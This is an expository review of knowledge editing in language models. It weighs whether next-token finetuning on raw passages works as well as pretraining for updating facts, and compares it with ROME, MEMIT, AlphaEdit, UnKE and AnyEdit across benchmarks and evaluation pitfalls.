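# Updating what a language model knows by next-token prediction: the argument and its reliability

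## How language models learn facts from text, and what editing them means

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train such models on enormous collections of text, from which they learn many facts, such as who governs a country or where a company has its headquarters. Some of this knowledge is wrong from the start, and some goes out of date because a model stops learning when its training ends. Training a new model for every correction would cost too much, so researchers look for ways to change what a finished model knows. One approach is to write the new fact as ordinary text and train the model a little further on it, in the same way that it learned everything else.

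### Predicting the next token

A model's input and output are text split into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Its behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Llama3-8B, which researchers in this field often use, has about eight billion of them. Most of the weights are in a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part (also called an MLP), which transforms the result at each position. For any sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next.

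Take the sentence "Edelman worked in London" and treat each word as one token. It yields three predictions (the probabilities here are invented):

| Tokens the model receives | Token that follows | Probability the model gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Edelman | worked | 0.10 |
| Edelman worked | in | 0.50 |
| Edelman worked in | London | 0.02 |

The next-token loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. For a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and a model with weights $\theta$, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, write it as

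$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\log P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1,\dots,x_t;\theta)$$

The loss for the example is (2.30 + 0.69 + 3.91) / 3, or 2.30. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the loss, here 10, so the model predicts the sentence about as well as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens at every step. A model that gave each correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

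Training lowers the loss through gradient steps. The gradient gives, for every weight, the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight grew slightly. A step moves all the trainable weights a small distance in the opposite direction: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)$, where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the distance. After a few such steps on this sentence, "London" becomes a likely continuation of "Edelman worked in". The formula doesn't distinguish the fact, "London", from filler such as "in", and the model learns each token as the continuation of everything that precedes it in the text. At each position, the model receives the true earlier tokens, even where it would have predicted something else. This practice, called teacher forcing, is harmless in training but causes problems in testing.

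### Pretraining, finetuning and adapters

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest round of next-token training. Developers usually follow it with instruction tuning, which teaches the model to respond to requests, and with preference alignment, which brings its responses closer to what people want. Continued pretraining uses the next-token loss again on new text, such as recent news or medical literature. *Bring Your Own Knowledge* (Wang, Stoll and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to expand a model's knowledge, describes the main danger as catastrophic forgetting, in which further training can overwrite weights that older knowledge depended on.

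Finetuning means training an existing model further, usually on a small dataset. Commonly, each training example pairs a prompt with a desired response, and the loss covers only the response. A raw-text update instead trains the model on a passage with no separate prompt. The model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so the passage serves as both context and target. This differs from continued pretraining mostly in scale, since the new text may be a single paragraph.

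Finetuning every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way, low-rank adaptation. They freeze a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, and add to it the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

$B$ is a $d \times r$ matrix and $A$ is an $r \times k$ matrix, where the rank $r$ is small. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. $B$ starts at zero, so the model at first behaves exactly as before. For a $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ matrix and a rank of 8, the adapter has 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with almost 17 million in the full matrix. After training, the developer can add $BA$ into $W_0$, so the model runs as fast as it did originally. LoRA limits the possible changes to the weights but does not change the loss, so a raw-text update can use either LoRA or full finetuning.

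### What counts as a successful edit

Knowledge editing means changing specific facts a model holds without changing the rest of its behavior. Most early work stated facts as triples of subject, relation and object. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) writes an edit as $(s, r, o \rightarrow o^*)$, where the subject and relation stay the same and a new object replaces the old one. An example is (United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson → Rishi Sunak).

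Researchers usually run three tests after an edit. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark built from ordinary question-answering datasets, and one of its items illustrates all three tests. In that item, the edit teaches the model that the photographer Grete Stern married Horacio Coppola.

- Edit success (also "reliability"): does the model give the new answer to the question used for the edit, "To whom was Grete Stern married?"
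- Generalization: does it give the same answer to a rephrased question, "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?"
- Locality: does it still answer unrelated questions as before, such as when the clock tower in London was built?

Some researchers add portability, which is whether the model also updates the consequences of an edit. If an edit changes who the British prime minister is, the model's answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too.

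Measured edit success depends heavily on how the tests are run. Much of the editing literature used teacher forcing at test time, which gives the model the correct answer's earlier tokens as it produces the later ones. Researchers also cut the output off at the length of the correct answer, which hid any nonsense that came after it. Yang and colleagues instead let models generate freely and stop on their own, and used another language model to judge the output. Average edit success fell from about 96% to 38.5% on their benchmark. It also fell steeply on two older benchmarks, so their benchmark's harder questions were not the main cause.

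The usual test of locality compares the edited model's answers with an answer key, but the original model may never have agreed with the key. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, checked 2,000 locality questions from ZsRE, a standard dataset, against an unedited Llama3-8B-Instruct. Only about 33% of the model's answers agreed with the key. On the other 67%, the model still got 37.6% of the answer tokens right under teacher forcing, because a token like "Institute" is easy to predict after "Massachusetts" whatever the question was. Liu and colleagues recommend comparing the model's output probabilities before and after the edit, without an answer key. This seems clearly right, since locality concerns whether the edit changed the model's other answers, not whether those answers are correct.

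### From a triple to a passage

News reports and encyclopedia articles state facts in prose rather than as triples, so unstructured editing takes a passage of prose as its input. *AKEW* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that compares the two kinds of input. One of its edits concerns Marek Edelman, a leader of the Warsaw Ghetto Uprising. As a triple, the edit is (Marek Edelman, worked in the city of, London). The claim is deliberately false, so a model that answers "London" after the edit must have learned it from the edit.

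The passage for the same edit runs to four sentences. It introduces Edelman as a Polish-Jewish political and social activist who spent much of his life working in London. It goes on to his part in the uprising, his later move to London and his campaigning for human rights there, then his work as a cardiologist, and ends with his legacy in London and around the world. Zhou and colleagues test a passage like this with a series of questions in the order in which the facts appear:

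1. What was Edelman's primary role in society? (A Polish-Jewish political and social activist.)
2. Where did he spend a significant portion of his life working? (In the bustling city of London.)
3. What was he known for his involvement in? (The Warsaw Ghetto Uprising.)

They also pose each item as an unfinished sentence for the model to complete. The order of the questions matters later, because models recall facts from some parts of a passage better than others. Edelman was in fact an activist who took part in the uprising, so a model may answer the first and third questions correctly without having learned anything from the passage. Scores on such questions therefore mean little unless they are compared with the unedited model's scores.

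One could turn the passage back into triples and edit the model with those. Wu and colleagues tried this, using ChatGPT to extract the triples, but the extraction lost some facts. In one passage, the new fact was that the original language of *Stacked* was Tamil. The extracted triples recorded that people speak Tamil in southern India and that *Stacked* had a team of programmers, but none linked *Stacked* to Tamil.

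### The benchmarks

AKEW contains three datasets. The first, which includes the Edelman passage, has 975 edits and builds on CounterFact, an older collection of false triples. Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT write a Wikipedia-style paragraph around each triple, with instructions to ignore whether the triple was true, and filtered out paragraphs that failed to convey the intended fact. The paragraphs average about 74 words. The second dataset has 436 edits with similar paragraphs. The third, WikiUpdate, has 1,067 real changes, such as a new prime minister, with text from Wikipedia that averages almost 200 words. On all three, Wu and colleagues scored whether the model recalled the one target fact, and on the second they also asked questions whose answers follow from the edits. The ordered questions that Zhou and colleagues used on the CounterFact part cover much more of each passage.

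*Everything is Editable* (Deng, Wei and colleagues, 2024) introduced UnKEBench, a benchmark of 1,000 passages that contradict what models learned in pretraining. Each passage comes with one main question whose answer is the entire passage, a paraphrase of that question, and several sub-questions with answers of at most 15 tokens. One passage describes a church organist named Maurice Le Boucher, and its sub-questions include how long he has played the organ (over 20 years) and where he works now.

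MQuAKE keeps to triples and tests portability with questions that chain two to four facts. In one item, the edits make James Watt the creator of *WALL-E* and move the University of Glasgow's headquarters to Beijing. The model must then name the city where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator is based. The full set has 9,218 items with invented edits and 1,868 with real ones. Zhong and colleagues wrote three versions of each question and count an item as correct if the model gets any of them right, which is lenient. On the same data, Zhou and colleagues count an item as correct if the edited model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. A model can pass that test and still produce a third answer when it generates freely, so the two sets of MQuAKE scores are not comparable.

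### The scores

Exact match accepts an answer only if it is the same string as the reference. It is easy to interpret, but it rejects correct answers that are written as full sentences or worded differently, such as "MIT" for "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Liu and colleagues found that exact match accepted only about 0.5% of the unedited model's ZsRE answers that the judge found to agree with the key.

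ROUGE-L gives partial credit based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference, allowing gaps. Precision is the share of the answer's words in that sequence, recall is the share of the reference's words in it, and F1 combines the two. Because all words count equally, a wrong answer can score higher than a correct one. If the reference is "In the bustling city of London", the wrong answer "In the bustling city of Warsaw" shares five of six words and has an F1 of 0.83. The correct answer "London" has a precision of 1 but a recall of one sixth, so its F1 is 0.29.

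In this field, researchers compute BERT Score by using a small separate network to turn the answer and the reference into vectors, then taking the cosine of the angle between them. Paraphrases that would score low on ROUGE-L can score high on this measure, but being on the right topic also raises the score. In *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?*, Xiong, Tan and Chen (2025) tested an unedited Llama3-8B-Instruct on UnKEBench's main questions, where the reference answers are passages of invented facts. It scored 63 out of 100 on BERT Score and 24 on ROUGE-L, so a BERT Score of 70 on that test is a poor result.

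Using a language model as the judge avoids the worst of these errors, and Yang and colleagues found that it agreed with human raters better than exact match did. Most results on unstructured editing still rely on ROUGE-L and BERTScore.

### Reproducing a text and answering questions about it

When a model is edited to learn a passage, "edit success" can mean that it reproduces the passage or that it answers questions about the individual facts in it. Deng and colleagues gave the edited model the main question it had seen during the edit and compared its output with the whole passage. Their editing method, UnKE, did almost perfectly on Llama2-7B-Chat, with a ROUGE-L of 98.7 and a BERT Score of 99.6. On sub-questions about individual facts in the same passages, the same edited models scored 42.5 out of 100 for factual accuracy. The model scored above 93 on the sub-questions when it had the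 passage in the prompt and its weights were unchanged, so their difficulty doesn't explain the low score.

Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama3-8B-Instruct and scored only the answers to specific questions. On the AKEW questions, UnKE reached a BERT Score of 50.6, the same as the unedited model. The researchers report that their setup broadly reproduces the original near-perfect results when the task is to repeat the text, so the change of task explains the gap.

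The model has different context when it recites a passage than when it answers a question about it. During recitation, each sentence it produces becomes context for the next, as in training, so a correct opening helps it produce much of the rest. Perplexity on the passage also depends on the passage's own text, because it measures how well the model predicts each token given the true preceding text. A user who asks where Marek Edelman worked supplies neither the opening of the passage nor the question that an editor trained the model on. The model has to produce "London" from a few words that it may never have seen in that order.

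## The argument that pretraining-style training is the natural way to edit

Pretrained models can often correctly answer questions about where a real person worked, even when the questions are worded unlike anything in their training text. They learned such facts by predicting the next token of ordinary prose, so some researchers expect the same training to work for edits.

### The premises

Zhou and colleagues give the argument in parts. Put together, it runs as follows:

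1. Language models acquire their knowledge of the world by next-token prediction on ordinary text.
2. Most new knowledge also comes as ordinary text.
3. Other editing methods first convert the text into triples or question-answer pairs, which loses information. Next-token prediction can use the text as it is.
4. Next-token prediction should therefore suit unstructured editing.

Zhou and colleagues call the approach "theoretically suitable" and add that its reliability for editing was still an open question. They spend much of their paper testing that reliability, and they found serious failures as well as successes.

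Xiong and colleagues, who are cited for the idea, make a narrower case. They trained models to give a passage as the answer to a question, not on raw text alone. They concluded from experiments that finetuning had done badly in earlier comparisons because of poor settings, such as computing the loss on only one token of the answer. This removes a reason to dismiss finetuning, but it doesn't show that editing should resemble pretraining.

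The premise that conversion loses information has some support. In the *Stacked* example, ChatGPT's triples left out the one fact that the edit was supposed to teach. But the amount lost depends on the model doing the converting, so this advantage of raw text should shrink as those models improve. Zhou and colleagues' comparison with triples doesn't measure the loss, because they made the triples directly from the test questions and so assumed perfect extraction. Lost information therefore can't explain any advantage raw text has in that comparison. Even if the training text keeps all the information, the model may not learn it in a usable form.

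### Same loss, different conditions

The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise: that pretraining works because of its loss, and that the loss will work equally well under other conditions. The conditions are in fact very different. The table compares one of Zhou and colleagues' edits with the pretraining of OLMo-7B, an open model of similar size. The batch size and learning rates for OLMo come from Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), who continued its pretraining for *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*

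| | Pretraining (OLMo-7B) | Edit (finetuning by Zhou and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters with a fact | A few for obscure facts, many thousands for famous ones | At most 25 |
| Wording | Usually varied | The same passage every time |
| Text in each training step | About 4 million tokens, mostly unrelated to the fact | The passage alone |
| Weights that change | All | The MLP of one layer |
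| Learning rate | 0.00028 early in training, 0.00010 late | 0.0005 |

The edit's learning rate is two to five times OLMo's. Training stops after 25 steps, or earlier if the loss falls to 0.01, a perplexity of about 1.01. At that loss the model predicts the passage almost perfectly, which it never does for most of its pretraining text. Zhou and colleagues also tested LoRA with adapters in the MLP of every layer, so not all of their edits were confined to one layer. Their main experiments used a single passage per edit, but they also tried training on several paraphrases of a passage and making up to 256 edits together.

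Unless these differences turn out not to matter, the success of pretraining is weak evidence that the edit will work, though the differences don't show that it will fail.

### How models acquire facts in pretraining

Chang and colleagues studied how a model learns new facts during pretraining. They had GPT-4 write 120 passages about things that don't exist, such as a government of Mars led by a politician named Zorgon. They resumed OLMo's pretraining from saved checkpoints and added these passages to some of the batches. Forty of the passages appeared once, another 40 appeared ten times in identical wording, 100 training steps apart, and the last 40 appeared ten times in different wordings.

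To measure learning, Chang and colleagues tracked the probability that the model gave to the last phrase of various test sentences. Some came straight from the passage, some were paraphrases, and others required the model to combine several statements in the passage. After each encounter with the passage, the probability rose within a few steps, then fell as training moved on to other text. The rise was largest for the original sentences and smallest for those that combined statements. If the model saw the passage again soon enough, the new gain added to what remained of the last one. They conclude that models acquire facts by accumulating many small gains, each of which partly fades.

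The fading followed a regular curve. Let $R(t)$ be the share of the total gain that remains $t$ steps after the peak that follows the last encounter. Then

$$R(t_2) \approx R(t_1) - a\log_{10}(t_2/t_1)$$

For OLMo-7B partway through pretraining, $a$ was about 0.25 for passages repeated word for word, so the model lost about a quarter of its original gain each time the number of steps grew tenfold. Extending the curve, Chang and colleagues estimated that the gain would disappear after roughly 100 billion further tokens. If a fact comes up less often than that, the gains can't accumulate, and the model may never learn it however long training lasts. This would help explain why models know little about obscure subjects. The estimate goes far beyond the 1,500 steps of forgetting they observed, so the exact figure is uncertain.

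Batch size made a large difference. With 128 sequences in a batch instead of 2,048, each encounter raised the probabilities more, but the estimated point of complete forgetting fell to about 3 billion tokens. An edit uses a far smaller batch, a single passage, so the model would probably learn it quickly and, if training continues on other text, forget it quickly too. Researchers often test a model immediately after an edit, before forgetting can happen.

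Repetition also affects how much a model can store. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models from scratch on biographies of up to 20 million invented people and estimated how many bits of information about these people each model had stored. When training presented every fact 1,000 times, the models stored about 2 bits per weight. With 100 presentations, a GPT-2-style model stored about 1 bit per weight. Allen-Zhu and Li think it plausible that one pass through Wikipedia presents a famous fact, such as the capital of the United States, 1,000 times.

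Mixing in seven tokens of text with no useful facts for every useful token cut the capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20 at 100 presentations per fact, but by only 1.3 at 1,000 presentations. Putting a special marker before each useful text shrank the reduction at 100 presentations to a factor of 2. These figures describe models with more facts to learn than they can hold, so they don't mean that a single fact needs 1,000 presentations. But they show that training with the same loss can store very different amounts of knowledge depending on repetition and the surrounding text.

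Varied wording also matters. Earlier in the same series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) found that models trained on a single wording of each biography could memorize the facts without being able to answer questions about them.

Not all of these differences favor pretraining. Unrelated text in pretraining interferes with learning a new fact, and an edit leaves that text out. But the same text also keeps reinforcing the rest of the model's knowledge.

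### What a pretrained model already has

One reply is that an edit needs fewer encounters because a pretrained model has already learned how to store and retrieve facts. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) provide good evidence for part of this. They trained a small model of 44 million weights on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. The researchers then tested the model on wordings it had not seen for that person.

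The model learned in three phases. It first learned which answers were common overall, for example which cities were frequent birthplaces. Its performance then stayed flat for a long time, at the level possible without information about any individual. Finally, it began to learn who had which attributes. The flat phase lasted longer with more people, almost in proportion to their number.

During the flat phase, the model was developing attention patterns that link a person's name to the place where it must predict an attribute. To test whether these caused the delay, Zucchet and colleagues trained a new model but replaced its attention patterns with those of a model that had already been through the flat phase. The new model had no flat phase. A pretrained model should already have such patterns, so an edit shouldn't need the part of pretraining's repetition that went into forming them.

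However, the results on OLMo limit this reply. Chang and colleagues compared versions of the 7B model that had trained on about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. The later versions gained no more from each encounter with a fact than the early one. Once a model has the basic machinery, more pretraining doesn't seem to make it learn individual facts faster. The 7B model did gain more per encounter than the 1B model, so even larger models may need fewer encounters.

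Zucchet and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears on the unstated premise. They took a model that had finished pretraining and continued training it with the same loss and the same kind of biographies, but about new people. Within a few hundred steps the model lost much of what it knew about the original people while learning very little about the new ones, though it did learn about them eventually. Part of the difficulty was that the model already gave confident wrong answers about people it had never seen, and training had to undo these. Including some of the old biographies helped the model recover its old knowledge but didn't prevent the initial drop.

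The attention patterns hardly changed during this training, so damage to the retrieval mechanism was probably not the cause. A simple feed-forward network with no attention showed similar behavior. Zucchet and colleagues therefore think the new facts overwrote old ones stored in the feed-forward layers, the same kind of layer that Zhou and colleagues' edits change.

This is strong evidence that the loss alone doesn't explain why pretraining works, but weaker evidence about editing a single passage, because the model was tiny and had to learn a whole new population. In related experiments that changed the population repeatedly, new people became easier to learn as training went on.

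### Which weights should change

Fernandez, Bisk and Strubell (2024) also question the argument in *Gradient Localization Improves Lifelong Pretraining of Language Models*. They suggest that ordinary next-token training changes the wrong weights, or changes the right ones too little. They measured gradient size in each layer of two GPT-2 models, on phrases that state a new or changed fact and on ordinary Wikipedia text. The gradients for the factual phrases were 4 to 15 times as large, especially in the early and middle layers.

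The size of this gap is hard to interpret. A factual phrase is only a few tokens long, while the comparison averages over whole sequences, where the gradients of different tokens partly cancel out. Factual phrases are also harder to predict than most text. The training results are more informative. Fernandez and colleagues trained the models on a year of Wikipedia edits and then measured perplexity on facts that had changed and on phrases about new entities:

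| Model and training | Changed facts | New entities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Base, before | 80.5 | 62.6 |
| GPT-2 Base, all layers trained | 83.4 | 72.4 |
| GPT-2 Base, selected layers trained | 74.6 | 65.1 |
| GPT-2 Large, before | 63.0 | 41.4 |
| GPT-2 Large, all layers trained | 56.7 | 44.0 |
| GPT-2 Large, selected layers trained | 55.2 | 44.2 |

Training all layers of the smaller model on a year of updates made it worse on both tests, where lower scores are better. The larger model improved on changed facts but got slightly worse on new entities. Limiting the training to layers with relatively large gradients on factual phrases helped most in the smaller model. The Wikipedia edits may not have included every fact in the tests, so some of the failures may reflect missing information. Still, both kinds of training used the same loss, and the results depended on which weights were trained.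 That gives some support to editing only part of a model, even though pretraining changes all of it.

### Learning a fact and revising a belief

The studies led by Chang, Zucchet and Allen-Zhu all used invented subjects, so nothing the models already knew contradicted the new facts. An edit often has to replace an existing answer and change whatever depends on it. Models acquire knowledge by next-token prediction, but that doesn't show that they can revise it in the same way.

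Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) develop this objection in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*. They treat editing as belief revision, the philosophical problem of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new. They assume, for the sake of argument, that a language model has beliefs and can keep them consistent. Some setting of its weights should then correspond to believing the new claim and having adjusted every related belief. But an ordinary edit only makes one output more likely, such as "Cowboy Carter" after "Beyoncé's last studio album is". It is unclear why a few gradient steps toward that output would also adjust the related beliefs correctly.

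Gradient steps on new text might lead a model to adjust its older beliefs if the model had learned a process for revising beliefs and the steps triggered it. Hase and colleagues doubt that models have learned such a process. Pretraining uses a fixed collection of text, and preference alignment uses a fixed set of human judgments. Neither requires a model to take in new information over time and adjust its older beliefs. More next-token prediction is therefore unlikely to trigger such a process.

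Hase and colleagues partly answer this themselves by citing work by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, in which models sometimes learned more during finetuning from sources that were useful for predicting later data. This suggests that training can teach a model something about which evidence to trust, but it doesn't show that the model will work out what follows from the evidence it accepts.

A better reply is that pretraining may never have needed a revision process. When a country gets a new prime minister, many texts report the appointment, and others mention the new prime minister's spouse, party and policies. A model that trains on all of them can learn the consequences from the texts without having to infer them. This reply supports updating a model by next-token prediction on many texts about a change, but not on a single passage, because a single passage states few of the consequences.

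Hase and colleagues also tested how far an edit spreads. They trained a model with 83 million weights on simple statements based on Wikidata, a public database of facts. In this artificial world, some facts made others more likely. Where people studied, for instance, affected their probable occupation. The researchers made each edit with rank-1 LoRA and used a separate statistical model to calculate what a rational reader of the same statements should believe before and after it.

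One edit changed Grace Stone Coates's university to San Salvador University, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The model learned the new university but not the new occupation. Across all edits that should have changed a related answer, it gave the edited fact correctly 100% of the time and the related answer 1% of the time. Facts about other people were almost unaffected.

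The model in this experiment was very small, and it did poorly on logically related statements even before the edits. It may have memorized each person's occupation separately, without learning how occupation depends on education. The experiment also didn't test whether adding the new fact during pretraining would have worked any better. It shows that a few gradient steps can change one fact without changing the facts that follow from it, but not that this problem is specific to editing.

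Two of Hase and colleagues' other objections apply differently to raw text. The first is that a typical edit gives the model a bare claim with no source or evidence. Raw text has an advantage here, because a passage can say who reported the claim, when and why. The second is that a model trained on many authors may learn to imitate what different authors would say, without having a single set of beliefs. This is a particular worry for raw-text updates, because a model can predict a passage perfectly by learning what that passage says, whether or not it treats the content as true elsewhere.

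Every editing method also faces the problem that the implications of an edit can be ambiguous. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, it is unclear whether it should conclude that both are American, that both are Canadian, or something else. In such cases, the model's failure to give the expected answer is weak evidence about the method.

### What the argument predicts

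There are two versions of the argument to test. In the strong version, next-token training on one passage is enough. If that is right, an edited model should:

- answer questions about facts from any part of the passage, in new wording and without the passage in the prompt;
- do better than models edited with triples or question-answer pairs, especially where conversion loses a lot;
- use the new facts in further reasoning as well as it uses old ones;
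- keep its other knowledge, including after further training.

The weaker version is that next-token training works for edits when the conditions are close enough to those of pretraining. Training on a single passage may fail, but results should improve as the model trains on more texts with more varied wording, and as other material is mixed in to protect what it already knows. If they don't improve, the trouble probably lies in next-token prediction itself. Zhou and colleagues lean toward this explanation. They suggest that facts learned in pretraining may also depend on the text that came before them, and that the solution may require a different training objective or model design.

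A fair test of either version compares how well the model handles edited facts with how well it handles facts it learned in pretraining. If it can't answer reversed questions about the pretraining facts either, the same failure after an edit doesn't count against the argument. The two sets of facts should also be similarly obscure, because the capital of France appears far too often in pretraining data to be a fair comparison with a fact the model learned from one paragraph.

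## How raw-text updates compare with purpose-built editing methods

If next-token training suits prose as well as its supporters argue, it should outperform methods designed specifically for editing, some of which work on triples and others on whole passages.

### Editing triples: ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit are locate-then-edit methods, which find the weights thought to hold a fact and apply a computed change to them. They treat a matrix $W$ in a feed-forward layer as a lookup table. At each token, the matrix maps a key vector $k$ to a value vector $v = Wk$. At the last token of a person's name, the value should carry facts about that person to later layers.

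Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AnyEdit*, set out the general procedure. To make a model complete "Marek Edelman worked in the city of" with "London", an editor does the following:

1. Choose a token and a layer. The token is usually the end of the subject's name, here "Edelman". To choose the layer, the editor uses causal tracing, which measures how strongly the hidden states at each layer affect the answer. A hidden state is the vector that represents a token inside the model.
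2. Leave the weights alone and find a vector $\delta$ that makes "London" likely when added to the hidden state $h$ at that token. Gradient descent does this by minimizing $-\log P_{h+\delta}(\text{London} \mid \text{prompt})$.
3. Change the weights so that the prompt produces $h+\delta$ without help.

ROME carries out the third step with a single formula. If $v^*$ is the value that the layer should now return for Edelman, the new matrix is

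$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,u^\top}{u^\top k}$$

Multiplying by $k$ gives $W'k = v^*$, as required. For any other key $k'$, the output shifts in proportion to $u^\top k'$. ROME keeps that shift small for common keys by setting $u = C^{-1}k$, where $C$ summarizes the keys from a large sample of Wikipedia text.

MEMIT spreads the change over several layers and can compute many edits together. AlphaEdit adds a safeguard for knowledge that should stay the same. Let the columns of $K_0$ be keys for that knowledge. AlphaEdit multiplies the proposed change $\Delta$ by a projection matrix $P$ for which $PK_0 \approx 0$. Then $(W + \Delta P)K_0 \approx WK_0$, so the layer's output for those keys hardly changes.

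Gangadhar and Stratos (2024), in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, point out that ROME and MEMIT require the words that name the subject to be specified. The subject is easy to identify in a triple but harder to identify in a paragraph that mentions several people and places.

### Editing passages: UnKE and AnyEdit

The change to one hidden state has to make only a word or two likely when the edit is a triple, but a hundred words when it is a passage. Jiang and colleagues cut texts to different lengths and found that editing success fell as the texts got longer, and that even strong methods worked poorly beyond about 100 tokens.

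UnKE and AnyEdit address this by pairing each passage with a question. For the passage about the organist Maurice Le Boucher, the question is what his profession is and why he is so sought-after, and the answer is the whole passage. UnKE changes the hidden state at the last token of the question so that the passage becomes the likely continuation. It then adjusts all the weights of one layer, including the attention weights, until the layer produces that state itself. Xiong and colleagues ran UnKE with 25 gradient steps for the first stage and 50 for the second.

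AnyEdit divides the passage into chunks, either at sentence boundaries or every 40 tokens or so. It changes the hidden state at the end of the question to make the first chunk likely. Then it gives the model the question and the first chunk, and changes the state at the end of that chunk to make the second one likely. After working through the passage, it updates the weights to reproduce all the changed states. This follows the way a model generates text:

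$$\log P(Y \mid X) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\log P(Y_k \mid X, Y_1,\dots,Y_{k-1})$$

where $X$ is the question and $Y_1,\dots,Y_K$ are the chunks. So AnyEdit, like next-token training, teaches each part of the passage as the continuation of everything before it. The main difference in what the model sees is the question at the front.

### How finetuning came to look weak

For years, papers on editing included finetuning mainly as a baseline to beat, and some of their criticism of it was fair. Gangadhar and Stratos trained GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, on 10,000 statements from ZsRE. It learned 99.9% of them, but its accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 21.4%.

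Other failures came from the way researchers ran the baseline. One common version, FT-L, computes the loss on only the last token of the answer. On UnKEBench's main questions, it lowered Llama3-8B-Instruct's ROUGE-L score from 24 before editing to 11.

*Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with *The Mirage of Model Editing*, identified another problem. Editing studies usually trained a model on one edit until it had memorized it, then moved on to the next without returning to earlier ones, whereas ordinary finetuning makes repeated passes over the whole dataset. Yang and colleagues compared the two procedures on 1,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, keeping the other settings the same. In the table, FT-M is finetuning with the loss on the whole answer, and AdaLoRA is a version of LoRA that gives more important matrices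 a higher rank.

| Method and measure | One edit at a time | Repeated passes |
|---|---|---|
| FT-M, edit success | 75.3% | 99.7% |
| FT-M, rephrased questions | 67.2% | 91.8% |
| AdaLoRA, edit success | 3.8% | 90.5% |
| AdaLoRA, rephrased questions | 3.3% | 69.7% |
| FT-L, edit success | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The cause was that later edits overwrote earlier ones. When Yang and colleagues divided the edits into five groups and trained on them in order with FT-M, the model scored 96% on the last group but only 51% on the first. With repeated passes over the edits, every group finished at 97% or more. FT-L still failed because its loss leaves out most of the answer, which no training schedule can correct.

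Repeated passes alone didn't protect the model's general abilities. Its average on five tests, which included mathematics and translation, fell from 57.3 before editing to 39.3 after FT-M. Computing each gradient step from a batch of edits, instead of a single one, recovered much of the loss. With batches and a better choice of layer, 3,000 ZsRE edits had a success rate of 99.0% and left the average at 57.0. On the same edits, AlphaEdit reached 64.5% and MEMIT 26.2%. On Qwen2.5-72B, 100,000 edits with the improved method had a success rate of 99.8%, and general ability fell only from 64.8 to 62.5. The models generated text freely in these tests, so teacher forcing didn't inflate the scores.

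The comparison does give finetuning an advantage, because its repeated passes require all the edits to be available together, while MEMIT and AlphaEdit process each edit only once. For edits that arrive over time, Yang and colleagues propose adding each one to the accumulated set and finetuning again. If 1,000 edits arrived one at a time, retraining after each one with a single pass over the accumulated set would use 500,500 training examples instead of 1,000. But at the reported 0.27 seconds per edit, finetuning on 3,000 edits takes about 14 minutes, so a developer could collect new facts and retrain once a day.

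### Finetuning on passages

Xiong and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about passages. They varied four settings:

- whether the loss covers the last token of the answer or all of it;
- whether training changes one layer or all layers;
- whether it changes attention or feed-forward weights;
- whether the prompt uses the model's chat template, the fixed markup that an instruction-tuned model expects around a user's message.

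The choice of answer tokens used to compute the loss had a large effect. One test finetuned a single feed-forward matrix of Llama3-8B-Instruct on AKEW passages, then asked the model a paraphrase of the training question. ROUGE-L was 65.5 when the loss covered all answer tokens and 10.9 when it covered only the last. The chat template also made a large difference, with AdaLoRA scoring 75.2 with it and 33.1 without it.

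With the best settings for direct finetuning, the model did better on the paraphrased questions than models edited by any of the purpose-built methods. To measure locality, Xiong and colleagues compared the model's output before and after the edit on Wikipedia passages and unrelated facts, where 100 means no change. The scores are ROUGE-L:

| Method | Paraphrased question | Locality |
|---|---|---|
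| AlphaEdit | 14.2 | 59.3 |
| ROME | 26.3 | 45.5 |
| UnKE | 34.1 | 43.3 |
| AnyEdit | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| Finetuning | 65.5 | 48.5 |

AlphaEdit had the best locality here, but the model learned little from its edits. On UnKEBench, finetuning again led on paraphrased questions, with 97.1 against 77.6 for AnyEdit, but it changed unrelated output more (a locality of 50.0 against 60.2). On AKEW, finetuning still led when the researchers trained on 100 passages together, scoring 49.2 on paraphrased questions against 31.4 for AnyEdit and 25.6 for UnKE.

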